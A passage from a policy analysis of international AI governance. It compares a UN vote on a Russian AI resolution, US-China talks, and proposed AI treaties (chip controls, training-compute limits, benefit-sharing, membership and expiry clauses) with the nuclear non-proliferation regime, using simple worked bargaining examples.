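| Against | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Paraguay |
| Abstained | Zambia |

The table lists only some of the states. Ireland also spoke against the draft on behalf of the European Union. Nuclear-armed states were on both sides of the vote, with Russia, China, India and North Korea on one and the United States and Britain on the other. The split looks more like a contest between Western governments and a coalition of their rivals and large developing countries than a divide between nuclear-armed and other states. But the many abstentions show that much of the developing world joined neither side.

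Chumakov said Western governments were using "tricks" to delay important decisions. The Russian technology site CNews reports that they particularly resisted the passages on sharing technology. Publicly, they gave other reasons. Ireland said the draft tried to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had held proper discussions. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

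Many governments that opposed the Russian draft have accepted the general aim of including poorer states. Most Western governments had voted for the UN panel nine months earlier, and in July 2024 the Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries to build AI capacity. Vedomosti counted 140 states backing that resolution, and the title of Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* indicates that the United States also supported it. Some of the governments that opposed the Russian draft probably did so mainly because Russia wrote it or because of how Russia handled the negotiation, although procedural objections can hide a dislike of the content, and Western governments do have companies to protect.

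Two developing countries raised other concerns. Mexico voted for the draft but asked other states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue. A government that cannot pay for experts and flights gains little from an open invitation or a sentence against monopolies. Cameroon made much the same complaint about nuclear security rules.

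### Talks between two powers

In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. No other country is included in these arrangements.

The arrangement resembles the drafting of the NPT, when other states could ask for changes only after the two superpowers had settled the main points. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against something similar in February 2026, seven months before the dialogue was announced. He said in India that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future (Digital Watch, *Keynote-António Guterres*, 2026).

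Excluded states do not necessarily object to talks between the United States and China. 118 governments voted for Resolution 80/23, which takes note of the two countries' 2024 statement on human control and urges other states to make similar ones. These governments seem to have found the promise useful because it restrained the two countries that made it, and they wanted more governments to make the same promise and report on it. The complaints that EconoTimes reports from the November debate were about the UN's own process and developing countries' part in it, not the American and Chinese talks.

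An agreement between the two powers on handling accidents would probably attract little opposition, since other countries would benefit without giving anything up. By contrast, an agreement on who else may have advanced chips or models would restrict states that had no part in writing it, and the two powers would be limiting their own competitors.

### Grievance and advantage

A government can raise a fair complaint for selfish reasons. One way to tell how much it cares about the principle behind the complaint is to check whether it accepts that principle when doing so would restrict its own power.

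Russia's positions on AI governance are inconsistent. In 2026 it asked the UN to prevent a few states from monopolising civilian AI. A year earlier it had voted against all three resolutions on military AI, as had North Korea, which co-sponsored Russia's 2026 draft. Russia had also argued that the nuclear-armed states should be the first to discuss nuclear command systems. It wants wider access to civilian AI, where it is behind, but prefers to leave decisions to a small group of states on nuclear weapons, where it is strong. The United States has been more consistent, opposing UN influence over both civilian and military AI, but its position is no more reassuring to other states. According to CNews, Trump told the UN that his country was far ahead of everyone in AI and meant to stay there.

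China is harder to judge. Its 2024 resolution offered developing countries help that some of them wanted, and at the Security Council in September 2026 China called for limits on AI and close cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said there that some major powers were trying to keep their superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". According to Oneindia, he had also used the 2024 resolution as an occasion to demand that the United States lift planned curbs on investment in Chinese AI. China would benefit most if those curbs ended. China also abstained on the resolutions on nuclear command systems and autonomous weapons, so it has been more willing to criticise American power than to accept scrutiny of its own forces.

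India has interests on both sides. It has a nuclear arsenal and abstained on the nuclear resolution, but it also wants better access to AI and voted for the Russian draft. The American chip rule would have placed it in the second tier.

Brazil and Mexico are better evidence of a grievance that does not depend on rivalry with Washington. Mexico led the effort behind a resolution to restrict AI in nuclear command systems, and Brazil co-sponsored it. Both also voted for wider access to civilian AI. Neither has nuclear weapons, so the nuclear resolution did not require them to give anything up, and both would gain from access to better technology. Still, in both cases they asked that countries have a say when they bear the risks of a technology they do not control.

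Zambia's request for funding is even harder to dismiss as great-power politics, because Zambia declined to support the Russian draft. Such countries also fear practical harm. A Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, told the Security Council in November that attackers now typically turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack in less than 24 hours, EconoTimes reported. A country that learns of the weakness a week later could be exposed to attack for days, whether or not its complaint is useful to Russia.

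## What could an AI agreement offer the states it restricts?

Most countries have no company close to training a frontier model. An AI agreement would therefore require them to give up something they do not yet have, as the NPT did for most of its early members. Researchers and politicians have proposed designs that differ widely in what they would offer these countries in return.

### Whom would the proposals bind?

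The design closest to the nuclear treaty is "NPT+". In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) use the term for a regime in which states stop a technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use. The leading states could go on developing it. Neither measure obliges anyone to disarm, so the restricted states would have to win an equivalent of Article VI separately.

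A second approach uses the supply of chips as an incentive. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests an International AI Agency that would monitor how governments regulate frontier AI and promote research and benefit-sharing. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if its regulation was certified, so a government could qualify through its own conduct. But the threat to withhold chips has little force against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

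The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Members would also locate existing chips, track new ones, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier.

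These limits would apply to all states, including the United States and China. Those two would form the agreement's governing council, which could later admit others with significant power or leverage over AI. Other members could keep using today's AI, and the proposal suggests offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join. Reluctant states might face sanctions, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear plants, many governments would want to know who decides when a project is dangerous enough to disrupt.

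Two proposals from 2026 differ mainly in who would take part. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" as a deal between the United States and China. They would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", but neither the American nor the Chinese government did. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that the signatories included leaders from Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore. The signatories want mandatory testing and outside review of companies' models, and they ask the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance.

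In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study a narrower bargain, in which a state that is behind in a technology race gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it in return.

| Proposal | Whom it limits | Who decides | What other states receive | What restrains the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | States without the technology | Governments, which enforce it themselves | Civilian technology, if it follows the NPT | Norms on use |
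| Secure Chips Agreement | States that want advanced chips | An international agency certifies each state | Chips, research and a share of benefits | Monitoring of their own regulation |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Every state | A US-Chinese council at first | Today's AI, security, access to infrastructure | The same training limits and checks |
| Plan A | The United States and China | The two governments | Less danger from a race | A pause from 2035 to 2040 |
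| Call for Control | AI companies and governments | Possibly a UN body | Common standards and incident reports | Tests and outside review, if they join |
| Sharing pact | The follower in a race | The two rivals | Some of the leader's discoveries | The follower can start racing again |

The draft superintelligence agreement puts the tightest limits on the states leading in AI, but it gives other states very little say. The Call for Control would give those other states a say, but it has no power over the two countries that matter most.

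### Would the leaders hold back?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If they are right, Plan A and the draft superintelligence agreement would require the United States and China to do something new.

Some recent writers think the United States and China would both gain from mutual restraint on frontier AI. Martin and Kelly (2026) call it the rational choice for each country in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. It also describes the usual objection, that each state could do better still by continuing while the other stopped. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that makes this objection, cites Alibaba's chief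 executive, who has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan shows what one company wants when its rivals are unrestrained, so it is weak evidence about what the Chinese government would accept if American companies stopped too.

*Agreements Have a Clock* offers a test for such a deal. Restraint lasts only while each country would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Suppose a country needs six months to catch up after discovering a breach. Cheating is pointless if the cheat still needs nine months to gain a decisive lead. If the cheat needs only three, the victim cannot respond in time, so each side has to watch the other much more closely from the start. As the time available shrinks, the monitoring may cost more than the two countries are willing to pay.

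Other states would depend on this monitoring but might not take part in it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible technical body staffed by representatives of certain member countries. Governments without representatives on it would have to take its reports on trust, unless the agreement gave them a right to see the evidence.

### How sharing could prevent a race

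In Stafford and Trager's model, two states compete for a technology that would give a great advantage to whichever gets it first. Research also produces useful discoveries along the way, some of which cause accidents that harm both states.

If the follower races, it has some chance of winning and keeps whatever it discovers, but it pays for the research. If it accepts a deal, it gives up the dangerous technology and receives some of the leader's discoveries. The deal is better for the follower when those shared discoveries are worth more to it than racing. The leader gains by sharing when handing over the discoveries harms it less than the risk of losing the race.

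The figures below are invented and much simpler than the model. The prize is worth 100. A follower that races also makes discoveries worth 15 and spends 10. When the leader shares a discovery, it loses half as much as the follower gains, because the leader can still use the discovery. The leader can share discoveries worth up to 40 to the follower without giving away the dangerous technology.

| Follower's chance of winning | Value of racing to the follower | Cost to the leader of matching it | Leader's expected loss from a race | Result |
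|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 + 15 − 10 = 7 | 3.5 | 2 | No deal: the leader would rather race |
| 20% | 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 | 12.5 | 20 | Deal |
| 50% | 50 + 15 − 10 = 55 | Cannot match it | 50 | No deal: the follower wants more than 40 |

The pattern matches the model's main result that, when the prize is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. The risk of accidents would make a deal easier in every row, because it makes racing worse for both sides.

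Paying a follower to stay out of the race works less well than sharing knowledge with it. The leader will eventually be so far ahead that it can stop paying, and a follower that expects this will refuse the offer. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. In the model, sharing also works without perfect monitoring by either side.

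China is the obvious follower today. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether sharing would work at that gap depends on how much each government values winning, which nobody knows. Kenya and Mexico cannot credibly threaten to race, so in the model the leader has no reason to share anything with them. By contrast, Article IV of the NPT protected the right to peaceful technology even for countries that could never have built a bomb. Countries without a realistic AI programme would have to bargain with something else, such as their cooperation against chip smuggling.

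Sharing discoveries can also increase risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, finds that a moderately hostile follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Shared discoveries that help it catch up could lead it to use the technology sooner. This is a reason to start by sharing methods that make AI safer but not more capable, to the extent that researchers can tell which methods those are.

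Nuclear history offers some precedents for sharing safety methods. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that similar sharing on AI would signal a wish to avoid a race. But Ding, a political scientist, shows that such help has been selective. The United States shared complex nuclear safety and security technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007, but withheld such technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Governments that distrust each other can share simple ideas, but sharing complex technology usually requires engineers to work together and may expose secrets.

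### When would a state join?

A state with a real option to develop advanced AI has to weigh that option against what the agreement offers. Suppose that the option is worth 10. By joining, the state gains 6 because its rivals hold back, and the leaders promise it benefits worth 8. Let *p* be the probability that those benefits arrive. The state will join if

6 + 8*p* ≥ 10,

which means that *p* must be at least 0.5. A government that has seen the nuclear-weapon states break several of their promises might well put it lower.

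The calculation changes if the state receives some benefits first or doubts that the leaders will hold back. In the third and fourth rows below, the gain of 6 is uncertain.

| Situation | Condition | Lowest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| All benefits come later | 6 + 8*p* ≥ 10 | 0.50 |
| Benefits worth 2 arrive on joining | 6 + 2 + 6*p* ≥ 10 | 0.33 |
| Leaders refuse inspection; the state thinks restraint 50% likely | 3 + 8*p* ≥ 10 | 0.88 |
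| Leaders accept inspection; the state thinks restraint 90% likely | 5.4 + 8*p* ≥ 10 | 0.58 |

Inspecting the leaders makes a big difference in this example. Without inspection, the state would join only if the promised benefits were almost certain. If it thought the leaders less than one-third likely to show restraint, even guaranteed benefits would not persuade it to join.

Early benefits encourage a state to join but can weaken its incentive to stay. Once the state has received its 2, staying is worth a further 6 + 6*p* and leaving is worth 10, so it stays only if *p* is at least 0.67. If the leader delivered all 8 at the start, staying would be worth only 6 from then on, and the state would gain more by leaving.

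The solution may be to provide early benefits that end if the state leaves. A state that withdraws can keep the chips it has imported, but it loses access to a data centre abroad. It then risks 2 by leaving, so the lowest *p* for staying is again 0.33. However, the data centre's owner could also cut off a state that had done nothing wrong. The IAEA fuel bank addresses this problem by letting buyers draw on a reserve under conditions set in advance, and an AI agreement could offer computing time on similar terms.

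The example leaves out sanctions against outsiders, which would lower the value of staying out, and rival offers, which would raise it. China made such an offer on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would promote technology sharing. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, sees creating the institution as the plan's real purpose, but a developing country might still get useful technology from the organization without accepting American restrictions.

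The example also assumes that governments decide only by weighing gains and losses. Knopf's work on the NPT suggests that a government might refuse terms it finds humiliating, even if they would leave it better off. And many states have no option worth close to 10. A state whose option is worth 3 would join for the restraint of others alone, without any promised benefits. The leaders may then be tempted to offer it nothing. It would probably still join, but it would have little reason to help when they later wanted stricter rules.

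### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Several differences between the technologies affect how long an unequal AI agreement could last.

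The NPT divides states into two classes by an event that is hard to dispute, a nuclear explosion before 1967. AI has no such event, so many proposals use the amount of computation in a training run, because regulators can know it before anyone knows what the model can do. But the proposed thresholds vary widely. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, while Scher and colleagues would ban training above a hundredth of that. Two models already available to download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much computation as the proposed ban allows.

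Better methods also let developers get more from the same amount of computation, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. Unequal rules are harder to defend when the limit is disputed and keeps changing. However, a limit on computation applies to projects, not countries, so an AI agreement may not need two classes of member. The same lack of a definition affects the new US-Chinese channel for AI incidents. The Tribune points out that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

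AI also spreads in a way that nuclear weapons do not, because a country that cannot train a model may still be able to run a copy. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the cost of the computing power for many frontier applications at about $100 million in 2024, but a single use of a model can cost a few cents. Costs at the frontier are rising. Belfield expects that, if trends continue, a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. So leading states may find it easy to stay ahead but increasingly hard to deny others any particular level of capability.

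For now, control over chips makes it easier for the leaders to enforce an unequal rule, because few companies make them. According to Belfield, only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. But a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or ways to train a model across many sites, would weaken the case for his plan.

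Private companies build most frontier AI, while governments own all nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this could make cooperation easier, since a government can fine a company but can hardly fine another state. They also warn that governments may take over more AI development once they see how far behind they are. Companies want customers, so they tend to spread the technology, which makes a division between countries harder to maintain.

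But private supply can be unreliable for foreign users. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to disable two of them. A foreign government that had counted on this access as its reward for restraint would have lost it through no fault of its own. Such an episode lowers *p* in the worked example.

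Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium and check that none has gone missing, but copying an AI model for military use leaves the original in place. The same model can also serve both purposes, as models that find software weaknesses do. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that inspection can ruin a cyber weapon, which is of little use once others know about it.

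Finding enough to offer the restricted states is probably the most serious obstacle to a lasting unequal agreement. Indonesia could renounce the bomb and still use nuclear technology in power stations and hospitals. If it renounced advanced AI, it might lose medical and industrial uses along with the military ones, so it would need much more in return. The states leading in AI could let Indonesian users reach a model through the supplier's servers without giving them a copy. That would preserve many of the benefits and let the supplier watch for misuse, but it would make Indonesia dependent on the supplier.

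### A small club or nearly everyone?

The best argument for keeping membership small is speed, because a limit on training would be useless if it took five years to revise. Scher and colleagues keep the initial council to two members because an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties have to approve changes. The NPT's amendment rule, by contrast, makes its text nearly impossible to change.

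Wider membership could also spread dangerous knowledge, because inspectors and the governments that read their reports learn from inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that states with a technical lead in some industries worried especially about losing their secrets, and seemed more concerned about checks on the stages of production in which they led. The United States would probably have the same concern about inspections of chip design. Sharing civilian technology is also risky, as India's first nuclear test showed. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a continuing debate over whether the policy of sharing did more harm than good.

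A small club, however, may look like an attempt by its members to keep their lead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to a RAND study that Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Hatz adds that AI proposals built around a club of advanced states risk dividing the world as the nuclear regime did.

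Countries outside an agreement can also undermine it by doing what its members have banned. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two powers would therefore need other countries to prohibit large training runs and report smuggled chips. This gives those countries some bargaining power, which they should use before they join.

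Comparing AI to weapons may exaggerate the case for a club. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare it to disease. Governments fighting an epidemic need early reports from wherever it begins, which may not be a powerful country. Likewise, an AI system that escapes its developer's control could cause damage first in a country with no AI industry.

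Different groups of states should make different decisions. A few technically advanced states could set training limits and revise them quickly, but they are poorly placed to judge who has broken the rules or who deserves benefits, because they might use those decisions to punish rivals and reward friends. The nuclear security summits showed that a small group can do useful work, but that excluded states may later refuse to build on its conclusions.

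### Making the terms fairer

Limits that also bind the leading AI states would do most to answer the complaint about unequal rights. The nuclear precedent is the series of American-Soviet arms treaties, which the Quincy Institute describes as generally narrow, often covering a single type of weapon, but strong on verification. A first AI agreement might likewise cover only the largest training runs and give inspectors good access to them. The precedent is imperfect because the superpowers mostly limited weapons they already had plenty of, while a cap on frontier training would stop the leading states from acquiring something they don't yet have.

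Deadlines make it easier to see whether leading states have kept a promise. The NPT set none for disarmament. Governments later met a deadline for negotiating the test-ban treaty but missed one for a fissile material treaty, and faced no penalty for missing it. Missing a deadline therefore needs to have a consequence. Under an AI agreement, the limits on other members could lapse if the leading states have not opened their largest data centres to inspectors within two years. The NPT does not tie its limits to disarmament in this way. But a breach by one leading state would then release every other member, including states whose restraint protects their neighbours, so it might be better to suspend only some of the limits.

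Offering benefits early has a precedent from before the NPT. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union gave up secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing nuclear technology with their allies. Soon afterwards they created the IAEA to place safeguards on that assistance. Sharing the technology before the controls were ready won friends but was risky, and China, one of the recipients, later built the bomb. AI leaders could begin with benefits that are harder to misuse, such as early warnings about software weaknesses, help with testing models, and computing time for hospitals and universities.

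Benefits could then continue as long as a state complied. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the NPT's conditional access to technology as a model. Chips would automatically record how people use them, inspectors would review compliance at set intervals, and penalties would increase in steps. Gradual penalties would suit poorer countries better than an immediate cut-off, since a small regulator may break a reporting rule by mistake.

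The IAEA's Board offers a model for sharing decisions, a compromise between control by a few advanced states and a vote for every member. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that 13 of its 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while all the members elect the other 22. A similar AI council would guarantee the leading AI states a voice without giving them a majority, but it would still be political. In *Safeguards, Strategic Behavior, and Great Power Competition*, Rotte, Alberty and colleagues (2026) examine how the Board dealt with Iran, South Korea, Egypt and Libya and conclude that alliances may make the agency less effective. Published criteria for finding a breach would limit such favouritism, because members would have to explain why they treated similar cases differently.

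An expiry clause would let restricted states reconsider if the leaders broke their promises. The NPT's members gave up something close to one when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. This mattered because, as the sharing model helps to show, a leader keeps its side of a bargain more reliably when the other side can still leave, and a renewal vote provides that threat without any state having to do so.

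A state also gives up less by joining an agreement that expires. In the worked example, the state might lose 7 instead of 10 by giving up the option for ten years. If temporary restraint by rivals is worth 5 to it instead of 6, it will join when 5 + 8*p* is at least 7, so *p* need only be 0.25.

Negotiators would have to decide whether the restrictions end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. Plan A's restart in 2040 is easy to check, but nobody can know today whether AI will be safe to develop further by then. A pause until researchers can control superintelligence has the right aim, but governments would argue about whether researchers had achieved it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats this as a trade-off between accuracy, ease of verification and precedent, and suggests that governments may have more confidence in conditions that have worked in earlier treaties.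 One compromise would be a fixed date with a vote on renewal, informed by an independent technical assessment.

An expiry date is risky if it applies only to the leading states. When New START ended, American and Russian forces lost their agreed limits, while the non-nuclear members of the NPT remained bound by theirs. An AI agreement could avoid this by ending the limits on leading states and on other states on the same day.
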